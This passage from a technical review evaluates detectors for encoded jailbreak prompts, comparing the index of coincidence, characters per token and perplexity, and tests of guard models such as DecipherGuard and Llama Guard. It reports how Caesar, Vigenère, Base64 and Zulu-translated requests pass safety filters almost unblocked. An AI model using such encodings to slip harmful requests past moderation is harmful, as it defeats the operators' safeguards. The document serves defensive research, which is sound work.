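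Some tables do satisfy the joint signature. Suppose a shop's product codes have six letters, one each for size, colour, material and so on. Each position uses four letters equally often, and no other position uses those letters. Overall, the codes use 24 letters evenly, so the normalised index is 1.08, as low as that of a Vigenère text with a long keyword. At width 6, however, each column contains only four letters and scores 6.5. The illustrative rule in the section on repeated groups, which required a score below 1.3 overall and above 1.6 at some width, would flag the table.

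The product codes' score of 6.5 is too high for a Vigenère text, whose columns are shifted language and should score around 1.7 to 2.1. If the rule also required the highest score to be below 2.5, it would no longer flag the product codes and would still flag the telegram (2.07) and Pommerening's long German ciphertext (2.18). But scores for short columns vary a lot, so the upper limit would also make the rule miss some ciphertexts.

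### Harmless ciphertext

Some ordinary users send real ciphertext. A student may paste in the Michigan Technological University exercise with the keyword SYSTEM and ask for a hint. Someone else may want to read a film spoiler in ROT13. A filter that flags these prompts correctly detects the encoding, but the operator would be wrong to treat the flag as evidence of harm.

Hobbyists produce ciphertext in many languages. The American Cryptogram Association publishes puzzles called Xenocrypts, whose solutions are not in English. LANAKI's lecture on them covers French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese and sets homework problems. Another lecture in the course, the association's *Xenocrypt Morphology*, covers Arabic, Russian, Chinese, Latin, Norwegian and Hungarian. A French Xenocrypt in a scrambled alphabet has the same high index of coincidence as plain French and fits English badly at every shift,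 so the classical tests would probably treat it as an unfamiliar language. They would not make this mistake with puzzles in Vigenère or ROT13.

A prompt containing a base64 image also meets the definition of an encoded prompt, although the encoding conceals no request. An operator who measures false alarms therefore has to decide whether the test is for encoding or for harmful intent. The student's exercise is a hit if the test is for encoding but a false alarm if it is for harmful intent, and improving the statistics will not remove that false alarm.

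### Evidence from web shell scanners

Security staff have for years used the index of coincidence on a similar problem, finding obfuscated web shells. A web shell is a script that lets someone run commands on a web server from a browser. Intruders plant them after a break-in and often obfuscate them, rewriting the code to make it hard to recognise. *Mitigating Webshell Attacks through Machine Learning Techniques* (Guo, Marco-Gisbert and Keir, 2020) describes a family of detectors that look for obfuscation with five features: entropy (a measure of unpredictability), the longest word, the index of coincidence, known signatures and the compression ratio. The detectors treat a low index as a sign of obfuscation.

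Neohapsis' *NeoPI* is a free scanner of this kind. It computes the index of every file in a folder and lists the lowest ten. The documentation includes a sample scan of a web server:

| Index | File |
|---|---|
| 0.0156 | shell3.php |
| 0.0178 | phpMyAdmin, Chinese language file |
| 0.0184 | weevely.php |
| 0.0217 | Joomla template |
| 0.0217 | Joomla template |
| 0.0225 | WordPress script |
| 0.0229 | mail program, Chinese language file |
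| 0.0239 | mail program, Chinese language file |
| 0.0240 | mail program, Chinese language file |
| 0.0248 | shell2.php |

The documentation doesn't label the files, but three of the names suggest web shells (Weevely is a tool that generates obfuscated ones). The other seven appear to be ordinary parts of well-known programs, and four of them are Chinese translations. Any threshold on the index that catches shell2.php would also raise false alarms on all seven. The list doesn't include shell.php, which is in the Joomla folder.

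The values are lower than those for letters. The whole scan averaged 0.0372, below 1/26, which makes sense if the scanner counts digits, punctuation and spaces as separate symbols.

Combining the index with the other tests helped only partly. shell3.php came first in the combined ranking and shell.php, previously missing, now appeared, but shell2.php dropped out of the top ten. Three of the Chinese files and the WordPress script ranked above weevely.php. Neohapsis recommends that administrators investigate at least every file in the combined list. HCW's *NeoPI*, a guide to the scanner, describes the tool as a guideline for administrators and not a foolproof solution. According to the guide, the index is meaningful only when compared with the value expected for that type of text. An input filter has to work out the type itself.

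The sample scan is a single anecdote, and without the total number of files it gives no false alarm rate. Bohannon and Holmes, in *Revoke-Obfuscation*, have better data on a related test. They wanted to detect obfuscated scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, and compared each script's letter frequencies $a_i$ with the average frequencies $b_i$ of ordinary scripts:

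$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two sets of frequencies match and falls as they diverge. Unlike the index, it depends on which letters are common.

In early trials on one script-sharing site, obfuscated samples stood out clearly, and a similarity below 0.8 seemed a good reason to investigate, but nobody could check how many obfuscated scripts the test missed. The researchers then collected about 408,000 scripts from several sources and built a labelled set of 5,674 clean and 5,590 obfuscated scripts. The test looked much worse on this set. It found only 37% of the obfuscated scripts, and 89% of the scripts it flagged were obfuscated, which implies about 256 false alarms, or 4.5% of the clean scripts.

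Bohannon and Holmes replaced the letter-count test with a classifier that uses 4,098 features, many of them taken from the structure of the PowerShell code. Knowing that structure helped far more than counting letters. The classifier missed about a tenth as many obfuscated scripts and raised half as many false alarms.

The US National Security Agency's *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020) warns that methods for detecting web shells may flag benign files. It says the best method is to compare the web application with a verified clean copy. An input filter can't do this because a new prompt has no clean copy.

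### How the base rate affects the flags

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is encoded and that a test has a hit rate of 95%. A million prompts then include 100 encoded ones, of which the test flags 95. The number of false flags depends on the other 999,900:

| False alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
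| 0.05% | 500 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

Nobody seems to know what share of prompts are encoded, and that share matters as much as the quality of the test. If one prompt in 100 were encoded, about half of the flags would be correct at a 1% false alarm rate. If one in 10,000 were encoded, only about one flag in 17 would be correct at a false alarm rate of 0.15%, the highest rate consistent with Pommerening's 2,000 English pieces.

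Prompts that aren't prose can cause more false alarms than English prose does. If 1% of prompts consist mainly of keys, Base64 images or random codes, and a low-index test flags nearly all of them, the false alarm rate is about 1% even if the test never flags prose. PromptPrint's sample from the WildChat archive can't show how common such prompts are, because Patel and colleagues kept only English prompts.

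A published test of script scanners illustrates the effect of the base rate. In *WebSHArk 1.0* (2015), Kim, Yoo and colleagues ran three scanners, not including NeoPI, on 809 web shells and 13,001 normal files. PHP Shell Detector found 381 of the shells and wrongly flagged 364 normal files, so about half of its flags were correct. But almost 6% of the files in the collection were web shells, a far larger share than on a healthy server.

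Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *Distilling Benign Knowledge with Fine-Grained AST Fragments* (2025), cite a study in which heuristic methods caught 98.47% of malicious files with a false alarm rate of 8.81%. Reducing false alarms to 0.17% also reduced the hit rate to 37.80%. Here is how these tests would do if only one file in 10,000 were malicious:

| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct flags |
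|---|---|---|---|
| PHP Shell Detector | 47.1% | 2.8% | 1 in 600 |
| Web Shell Scanner | 67.9% | 2.3% | 1 in 340 |
| Letter frequencies of PowerShell | 37% | 4.5% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Heuristics, sensitive setting | 98.5% | 8.8% | 1 in 900 |
| Heuristics, strict setting | 37.8% | 0.17% | 1 in 46 |

The strict setting misses most of the malicious files, but its flags are about 20 times more likely to be right than those from the sensitive setting. Linux Malware Detect, the third scanner that Kim and colleagues tried, matches files against known examples. It found 35% of the shells and had no false alarms.

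False alarms also take up people's time. Gao and colleagues report that their method removed more than 700 false alarms a day from a cloud provider's system and saved about 30 hours of expert work, or roughly two and a half minutes per alarm. A chatbot with a million prompts a day and a 1% false alarm rate would generate 10,000 false alarms a day, which would take more than 400 hours to review at the same pace. Gao and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms start ignoring real ones.

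Even fewer flags are useful if the operator cares only about harmful requests. If one flagged prompt in six is encoded, and one encoded prompt in five hides a harmful request, then about one flagged prompt in 30 hides a harmful request.

### Turing's method for combining tests

A filter can run several tests, and it needs a rule for adding up their results. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, Turing sets out what he calls the factor principle, better known as Bayes' theorem:

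$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if the theory is true}}{\text{probability of the evidence if it is false}}$$

The fraction is the factor for that piece of evidence. His example concerns a man's cause of death, with invented figures. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two thirds of those who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men. The man's death in bed therefore multiplies the odds by (2/3)/(1/4), or 2.67. The man's father also died of heart failure, which gives a factor of 2.4, and the man slept on the ground floor, which gives a factor of 10. Together the three factors multiply the odds by 64, to 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

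Turing took logarithms so that he could add instead of multiplying. His unit is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so ten decibans multiply the odds by 10. For the prompts above, prior odds of 1 to 9,999 are −40 decibans. A flag from a test with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate has a factor of 95, or about +20 decibans. The total is −20, so the odds are still about 100 to 1 against an encoding. If the test doesn't flag a prompt, that is evidence against an encoding, with a factor of 5/99, or −13 decibans.

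A second test with the same rates would add another 20 decibans and bring the odds almost to even, but only if the two tests are independent. This means that, within each group of prompts, encoded and ordinary, the result of one test doesn't change the chances of the other. The index and chi-squared measured against an even alphabet are not independent, because with matching thresholds they always flag the same prompts. The second flag therefore has a factor of 1 and adds no evidence.

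Turing's paper on repetitions applies the same rule to repeated groups when two enciphered messages are laid side by side. Apart from a tiny correction, the formula is

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_r \mu_r k_r - \nu L$$

where $k_r$ is the number of repeats of exactly $r$ letters, $\mu_r$ is the weight of each, and $L$ is the length of the overlap. Repeats raise the odds that the messages are correctly aligned, and every additional letter of overlap lowers them slightly, so a long stretch with few repeats counts against the alignment. He obtained the weights by comparing how often repeats occur in plain language and by chance. A filter would need the corresponding counts for code and logs, since their repeats are so much more regular than those of prose.

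The method can also mislead if it leaves out a possible explanation. Turing imagines three messages that all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guesses that a rule fixing those letters has a prior probability of 1 in 5 million. Coincidence would produce the pattern once in 676³ (about 309 million) cases, so the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He calls this argument partly fallacious because it considers only a rule and pure chance. The cipher might instead be a simple substitution in which VG stands for a common pair such as TH. He also considers probability less useful for diagnosing the type of cipher than for finding a key, unless there are definite rival theories.

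For an input filter, the rivals are the ordinary inputs that resemble ciphertext. Suppose that a million prompts include 100 long Vigenère texts and 5,000 that consist of keys or other random strings. A low overall index turns up in 95% of the Vigenère texts, 99% of the random strings and 0.1% of everything else. Among the prompts with a low index, the column-wise index then rises at some width in 80% of the Vigenère texts, 1% of the random strings and 5% of the rest. All of these rates are invented for the example:

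| Type of prompt | Number | Low index | Low index and a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigenère | 100 | 95 | 76 |
| Random strings | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 |
| Everything else | 994,900 | 995 | 50 |
| Share that is Vigenère | 0.01% | 1.6% | 43% |

Most prompts with a low index are random strings, and the column-wise index is valuable because it removes almost all of them. A third test that also reacted to evenly spread letter counts would have removed few of them. Tables like the shop's product codes would pass both stages, so if they were common in the traffic, they would need their own row and the 43% would be too high.

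## Characters per token and perplexity compared

The index of coincidence gives a Caesar-shifted text the same score as the original because it ignores which letters appear and in what order. Tokenizers and language models depend on both, and they provide two other measures of how odd a text looks that take little compute. Characters per token is the average length of the pieces into which a tokenizer cuts the text, and perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts it.

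### How a tokenizer cuts up ciphertext

Many language models use byte-pair encoding. Developers build the tokenizer from a large collection of text before they train the model. The procedure starts with single bytes, which in English are single characters. It finds the most common adjacent pair, makes that pair a new token, and counts again with the new token as a unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, so only frequent strings become long tokens.

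The train sentence from the section on shifted alphabets is long enough to show the effect. Suppose it is the only training text and that tokens can't cross spaces. The most frequent pair is IN, which occurs four times. TH comes next with three, then TH joins E to make THE, and N joins IN to make NIN, which is in both NINE and MORNING. No other pair occurs more than once, so training stops after four merges. Here is how many tokens the tokenizer needs for three versions of the sentence:

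| Version | Letters | Tokens | Letters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42 | 30 | 1.40 |
| Backwards | 42 | 38 | 1.11 |
| ROT13 | 42 | 42 | 1.00 |

ROT13 turns THE into GUR, which is not in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into single letters. The backward version does slightly better because NIN reads the same in both directions.

Real tokenizers have vocabularies of well over 100,000 tokens, including most common English words. Zychlinski and Kainan use 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech to show how encoding lowers the number of characters per token. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original text into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of 3, it splits the text into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

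### The characters-per-token experiment

Their test used 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections, each in its original form and in the five encodings listed in the first section. That makes about 120,000 texts. They computed the average characters per token with four tokenizers and chose the threshold for each that best separated the original prompts from all the encoded ones. Accuracy is the share of texts that fall on the correct side:

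| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other encoding | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

The last column is inferred from the others, not taken from the study. For any one tokenizer, the accuracy is the same for Base64, binary digits, leetspeak and the Caesar shift, so nearly all the errors were probably the same English prompts, wrongly flagged by the test. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an error rate of 0.4% on the 39,632 texts in each comparison is about 160 errors, or 0.8% of the 19,816 English prompts. If so, the extra errors on reversed text are misses, about 0.4% of the reversed prompts.

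Pooling all five encodings gives accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9%. These are higher only because encoded prompts outnumber ordinary ones by five to one in the pooled set, so false alarms count for less. In real traffic, ordinary prompts almost certainly outnumber encoded ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is encoded, and a test catches every encoded prompt but wrongly flags 0.8% of ordinary ones, about one in 81 flagged prompts is encoded.

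Even so, a flag from this test provides about 21 decibans (Turing's unit) of evidence that a prompt is encoded, whereas a flag from the index of coincidence provides no evidence of a Caesar shift or reversed text.

Zychlinski and Kainan don't mention setting aside any prompts for testing, so they seem to have measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to set the thresholds. This probably matters little, since they fitted only one number per tokenizer to about 120,000 texts. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern, because nearly 60% come from two collections, one named after the video game Dota 2 and the other after Science On a Sphere, a globe display for museums. People who paste in log files or spreadsheets may get false alarms much more often.

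Nobody seems to have published a replication in the year since the study appeared.

### Short prompts and mixed prompts

The index needs about 100 letters to distinguish English from evenly distributed letters. Zychlinski and Kainan plotted the share of prompts flagged against prompt length and concluded that their test works from about three tokens with all four tokenizers. Three tokens of Caesar-shifted English is about six characters.

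A single word can noticeably change an average over so few tokens, though. A prompt consisting of a rare surname or a serial number could easily fall below the threshold.

For a long prompt, the average number of characters per token has the same dilution problem as the index. If the King passage is typical, with 4.8 characters per token for English and 2.1 for ciphertext, a prompt in which 15% of the characters are ciphertext averages 4.0, far above GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92. The average falls below the threshold only when about half of the prompt is ciphertext.

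Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window and show one example, a partly Base64-encoded text scanned five tokens at a time. They give no false alarm rate for windows. An English prompt of 1,000 letters has about 260 tokens, or 52 separate windows of five. If each window had the same 0.8% false alarm rate as a whole prompt, about a third of such prompts would contain at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably higher, because an average over five tokens varies more than an average over a whole prompt.

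A window of 30 or 40 tokens would be a reasonable compromise. In ciphertext, it would still be shorter than the 100-letter window that the index of coincidence needs.

### Vigenère text

The experiment did not include the Vigenère cipher, but token counts from another study suggest how it would have done. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, enciphered 501 English texts in nine ways and counted the tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, an older one than GPT-4o's. These are the averages for the ciphers that leave the length of a text unchanged:

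| Version | Tokens | Ratio to plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 96 | 1.00 |
| Caesar, shift of 3 | 238 | 2.48 |
| Reversed alphabet | 234 | 2.44 |
| Vigenère, keyword SECRETKEY | 231 | 2.41 |
| Rail fence, a way of shuffling letters | 219 | 2.28 |

Vigenère leaves the text's length unchanged, so characters per token fall by the same factor as the token count rises. If the token count rises by a factor of 2.41, English that averages 4.8 characters per token would drop to 2.0. It would stay above 2.92 only if the plaintext averaged more than seven.

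This evidence is indirect. The ratios are averages over all the texts, so they don't show how many individual ciphertexts would cross a threshold, and nobody has set a threshold for this tokenizer. But Vigenère raises the token count almost as much as the Caesar shift, which the test catches nearly every time, so the test probably wouldn't do much worse on Vigenère.

Characters per token also can't identify the cipher, because the ratios are similar for a Caesar shift, a scrambled alphabet and a Vigenère text. The shift search and the column-wise index can distinguish these ciphers if the text is long enough.

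Tests may leave out Vigenère partly because language models used to be very bad at decoding it. None of the seven models that Maskey and colleagues tried recovered more than 3% of the Vigenère texts exactly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 98% of the Caesar texts without any examples. An encoded prompt that the main model can't read poses little danger. This reason is weaker now that Copilot can solve a Vigenère text without the key, as it did in the University of Ottawa's lecture.

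### Source code and figures

Zychlinski and Kainan give no separate result for code, but we can make a rough estimate from the short Python program in the previous section. It has 90 characters, counting spaces and line breaks. If each word, symbol, and line break with its indentation becomes one token, it has 26 tokens, or about 3.5 characters per token. That is above all four thresholds, but closer to them than the King passage is.

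Minified scripts would average fewer characters per token. The average could fall close to 1, because nearly every character in a fragment such as "a=b+c;" is a separate word or symbol. Minified code is therefore likely to cause false alarms, as it may with the index of coincidence.

Tables of measurements can cause false alarms when characters per token is the test, but not with the classical tests. GPT-4o's tokenizer puts at most three digits in a token, so it splits 102.4 into at least three tokens, which gives at most 1.7 characters per token. By this measure, a column of such figures would look as unusual as ciphertext. The index of coincidence ignores digits if the filter keeps only letters, so the figures wouldn't be flagged.

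Encryption keys and images in Base64 set off both kinds of test. Requiring both tests to agree would remove the false alarms on tables of figures, but not those on keys and images.

Base64 can be tested for more directly. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) first checks that the text is long enough and that most of its characters belong to the Base64 alphabet, then tries to decode it. The character check alone does little to separate Base64 from ordinary English, because every English letter is also in the Base64 alphabet. Trial decoding is much more informative. NINE is valid Base64, but it decodes to three bytes that aren't valid UTF-8, the usual way of storing characters. A compressed image in Base64 will almost never decode to valid text either, so a filter that requires readable output can tell images from encoded requests.

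The Kasiski examination can also give a misleading result on Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. A word that occurs twice in the plaintext produces the same string of characters only if the occurrences are a multiple of three bytes apart, which puts the copies in the Base64 a multiple of four characters apart. An analyst who counted every character would find a period of 4, as if the text had been encrypted with a four-letter keyword.

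### Chinese, Arabic and a second tokenizer

Chinese and Arabic prompts score much lower than English ones, and Zychlinski and Kainan report that the test is much worse at telling them from encoded English. This is hard to avoid for Chinese because many words are only one or two characters long, so even a token that covers a whole word falls below the threshold.

Their remedy is to run a second tokenizer that learned from English, such as the one for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It has few tokens for Chinese and often has to split a single character into fragments. Each fragment, when decoded separately, still produces at least one character, often only a placeholder. The filter decodes every token separately and computes

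$$r = \frac{\text{total characters from the separate tokens}}{\text{characters in the text}}$$

GPT-2's tokenizer needs six tokens for the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?"), so $r$ is at least 2. For English and all five encodings of it, $r$ was 1. The filter can therefore set aside prompts with $r$ above 1 and apply the threshold only to the rest.

The second tokenizer prevents false alarms on these scripts, but the filter then can't classify text written in them. Zychlinski and Kainan leave out enciphered Chinese and Arabic, saying there is no concrete evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

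They also give no results for ordinary prompts in other languages that use the Latin alphabet. The remedy may not help with Polish or Finnish, which are written mostly in plain letters. Their words are probably less common in the training text than English words, so the tokenizer would split them into shorter pieces. The index of coincidence doesn't have this problem with German, French or Spanish.

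### Perplexity filters

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came $i$-th, the perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

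The filter has to run a language model on every prompt, which takes far more computation than counting tokens, although the model can be small. Zychlinski and Kainan tried three models with between 270 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In all three, perplexity alone did not clearly separate the original prompts from the encoded ones, but plotting perplexity and characters per token together did.

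Part of the explanation is that perplexity is an average per token, and ciphertext has shorter tokens. Guessing the next two letters is easier than guessing the next whole word. Suppose an English text and a ciphertext both have a perplexity of 100, which is 6.6 bits of surprise per token. At 4.8 characters per token, the English has 1.4 bits per character. At 2.1 characters per token, the ciphertext has 3.2 bits per character, more than twice as many.

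Some encodings are also easy to predict. A model that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 has a perplexity of only 2 on a binary string split into single characters. Morse code has a similarly small set of symbols.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) compares how often GPT-4o deciphered texts with and without a perplexity filter in front of it. For harmless texts under a Caesar shift, the share it recovered exactly fell from 90% without the filter to 10% with it, which suggests that the filter blocked almost nine in ten. For Morse code, the share was 86% without the filter and 90% with it, so the filter blocked few of those texts, if any.

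The filter had much the same effect on harmful Caesar texts. GPT-4o recovered 76% of the instructions without the filter and 6% with it. The samples were small, with only 78 harmless texts and 100 harmful instructions per cipher, but the pattern is clear.

### A threshold that did not transfer

Yang and colleagues used a perplexity filter as a baseline for DecipherGuard. It caught 28.67% of the jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests disguised or reworded to get past safeguards, but it also flagged 26.75% of 2,000 safe prompts (535). A flag was therefore practically worthless as evidence, since it multiplied the odds of a jailbreak by only 1.07, or 0.3 decibans.

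The hit rate is weak evidence of how well the filter detects encoded prompts. Only three of the ten kinds of jailbreak were obfuscations (Base64, a Caesar shift and translation into Zulu), and the rest mostly wrapped the request in fluent English or in code. If the filter had caught every obfuscated prompt and nothing else, it would have scored 30%. The reported 28.67% could therefore come from detecting the encodings well and almost none of the other attacks, or from mediocre detection of every kind. The filter flagged 15.86% of the same harmful requests without any jailbreak, and Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the obfuscations.

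The false alarm rate is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues took a threshold of 106 from an earlier study of prompt injection, and they say it was chosen to keep false alarms on safe prompts within 1%. On their own safe prompts, a 1% limit would have allowed 20 false alarms.

The 1% probably applied to different texts. The safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, many of them short. Short prompts tend to have high perplexity because the model has little context for the first few words. Using a different language model could have the same effect, since each model has its own scale of perplexity. The paper does not show which happened, but either would mean that someone reused a threshold without checking it.

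The filter even flagged safe prompts more often than plain harmful ones. Its false alarm rate was 26.75% rather than the promised 1%, which would mean 267,500 false alarms in a million safe prompts instead of 10,000.

Characters per token could have the same problem. A threshold of 2.92 suits one tokenizer and one set of English prompts, so an operator with different users would need to measure it again. The advantage is that this requires only a sample of the operator's own prompts and the tokenizer the main model already uses.

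### The missing test of the classical statistics

Nobody seems to have published a test of the index of coincidence or the Kasiski examination on prompts to a language model. The cipher classifiers described earlier used both kinds of statistic, but applied them to passages from books.

The nearest example in use is NeoPI, a web shell scanner. Its Debian manual page lists a separate option for the index of coincidence but recommends running all the tests together.

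Some developers of prompt filters use decoding instead of statistics. *llm-fw*, an open-source filter, tries a long list of decoders, including Base64, Morse code, Caesar shifts and reversed text, and searches the results for suspicious phrases. This method needs no threshold for how odd a text looks, but it only works for encodings on the list.

A direct test would be easy to run because Zychlinski and Kainan have published their prompts and the code that encodes them. A researcher could add Vigenère copies with keywords of different lengths and compute every score on the same texts. To get a realistic false alarm rate, the researcher would also have to include samples of source code, tables and other languages.

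### The tests side by side

On present evidence, characters per token is the better first test for English traffic. It catches Caesar shifts and reversed text, which the index of coincidence misses, and it needs much less text. The classical tests are more useful afterwards, for identifying which cipher a flagged prompt uses.

In the table below, M marks a measured result, though not always one measured on prompts, and I marks a result inferred from the mathematics or from related measurements. "Shift search" is the chi-squared test at all 26 shifts. "Joint signature" is a low overall index of coincidence that rises at one column width. The encoded texts are English and have at least 100 letters. In the last three rows, any flag is a false alarm.

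| Input | Index of coincidence | Shift search | Joint signature | Characters per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar shift | misses (I) | flags (I) | misses (I) | flags (M) | flags most (M) |
| Vigenère | flags most, except with very short keywords (I) | misses (I) | flags longer texts (I) | flags (I) | probably flags (I) |
| Scrambled alphabet | misses (I) | misses (I) | misses (I) | flags (I) | flags most in a reversed alphabet (M) |
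| Reversed text | misses (I) | misses (I) | misses (I) | flags (M) | unclear, measured only with other encodings (M) |
| Base64 of a text | unclear (I) | misses (I) | unclear (I) | flags (M) | unclear, measured only with other encodings (M) |
| Source code | passes, unless minified (I) | passes (I) | mostly passes (I) | passes, unless minified (I) | unclear (I) |
| Chinese | flags if it counts every symbol (M) | passes, no letters to count (I) | passes (I) | flags without a second tokenizer (M) | depends on the model (I) |
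| English prose | flagged 0 of 2,000 pieces (M) | rarely flags (I) | rarely flags (I) | flags about 0.4% to 1.2% (I) | flagged 26.75% in one study (M) |

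## Decoding a flagged prompt before moderation

The third premise of the case for the classical tests is that acting on a flag improves moderation. That depends on how the filter would have handled the prompt unflagged and on how the operator responds to the flag.

### How ordinary filters treat ciphertext

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two openly available filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. In plain text, the filters blocked 98 and 99 of the harmful prompts. When the researchers enciphered the same prompts with a Vigenère key or a Caesar shift of 3, or encoded them in Base64, neither filter blocked any. With samples of 100, the true blocking rate could be as high as 4%.

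A filter can miss an encoded prompt because it fails to recover the meaning, or because it recovers the meaning and still returns "safe". Decoding the prompt first helps only with the first kind of failure. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful content from the filters' internal activity on plain prompts, then applied it to encoded ones. The classifier gave no usable signal on real ciphers, so it could not show which failure had occurred. But the general-purpose models underlying the two filters could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings tested, respectively, so in many cases the filters probably failed to recover the meaning.

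Zhang and colleagues also found little evidence that either filter reacts to an encoding's appearance alone. A test that does would therefore give the operator information these filters don't use.

### What a flag could trigger

Blocking every flagged prompt is the simplest response, but it is also the hardest on honest users. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes guardrails for AI agents, gives an example of a benign prompt that asks the model to decode "Hello World" from Base64. A filter that blocked on format alone would refuse this prompt and the student's cipher homework. When few prompts are encoded, most of the people refused would not have sent an encoded prompt.

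The operator could instead ask the user what the text is. If the user knows the key and supplies it, the filter can decipher the text and does not have to trust the user's description. This does not help a user who has found a puzzle and wants the model to solve it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well asking works.

Closer review means sending the prompt to a person or a more capable model. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for prompts that score near its filter's threshold, while the filter handles clear cases immediately. One version of the filter wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, too many to refuse outright. Review by a second model is affordable if flags are rare. If 1% of prompts go to a model that costs as much to run as the main one, the computing bill rises by about 1%.

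Decoding turns the flagged text back into ordinary language, so the usual filter can classify it by meaning. The homework passes because its plaintext is harmless. Decoding also helps with false alarms, since an encryption key or a list of product codes has no plaintext to recover.

### DecipherGuard

Yang and colleagues built DecipherGuard to put decoding in front of LlamaGuard, using the same Llama Guard 3 model that Zhang and colleagues tested. The decoding layer works as follows:

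1. Try to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. Run a language detector that covers 75 languages.
3. If the text does not appear to be English, try the 25 Caesar shifts and look for one that produces recognisable language. Send text in another language to Google's translation service.
4. Pass the result to LlamaGuard for a verdict.

For the evaluation, Yang and colleagues took 1,879 unsafe prompts and disguised each in ten ways, which gave 18,790 jailbreak prompts. They used a tenth of these to fine-tune the filter and another tenth for validation, and kept the rest for testing. They also collected 2,000 safe prompts. In the revised version of the paper, which first appeared in September 2025, the hit rates for the three obfuscations are:

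| Disguise | LlamaGuard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar shift | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Translation into Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

These gains belong to the whole system, which includes fine-tuning as well as decoding. The fine-tuning adds a small set of new parameters, about 0.06% of the model's size, and trains only those. Yang and colleagues report the effect of each part only for all ten disguises together:

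| System | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard alone | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

Once the filter has been fine-tuned, decoding adds less than two percentage points. But seven of the ten disguises are not encodings, so this table understates how much decoding helps with the three that are.

Because each disguise makes up a tenth of the test prompts, the effect of decoding on the three obfuscations can be roughly estimated. If decoding has no effect on the other seven disguises, the 18.58 points it adds to LlamaGuard's overall hit rate must come from these three, raising their average hit rate from 13% to about 75%. LlamaGuard's hit rate on the same unsafe prompts in plain text is 81.64%, so decoding alone recovers most of the lost detection and can't be expected to raise the rate much above that figure.

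Fine-tuning alone gave a more surprising result. The fine-tuned filter caught 92.31% of prompts overall, so even if it caught all of those in the other seven disguises, it must also have caught at least 74% of the obfuscated prompts, without a separate decoding step. It may have learned to decode them, or it may have learned that anything that looks encoded is unsafe. The training examples would encourage the latter, because they were all jailbreak prompts labelled "unsafe".

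DecipherGuard wrongly flagged 1.12% of the 2,000 safe prompts, compared with 0.13% for LlamaGuard. Every safe prompt was in plain English, so a filter that flagged every harmless Base64 message could have had the same false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless encoded or foreign-language prompts could trigger the decoding layer, but they leave measuring that effect and the layer's running time to future work.

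Even on plain English, Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate depends heavily on the prompts. It flagged 0.13% of Yang and colleagues' safe prompts but blocked 23 of the 100 harmless prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test. Those 100 prompts were much harder to judge because they shared their topics with harmful ones. A student's enciphered homework could also be wrongly blocked after decoding if its plaintext touched on a sensitive subject.

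### Decoders for Base64 alone

A test of Reflex-Guard measures the effect of decoding more cleanly, though only for Base64. Reflex-Guard is a small classifier that judges a prompt from a numerical summary of its meaning. Ahmed and colleagues gave it 100 harmful prompts in Base64, with and without a step that finds and decodes such text. It caught 7% without decoding and all of them with it. Nothing else changed between the runs, so the whole gain came from decoding. The added step took less than a tenth of a millisecond per prompt.

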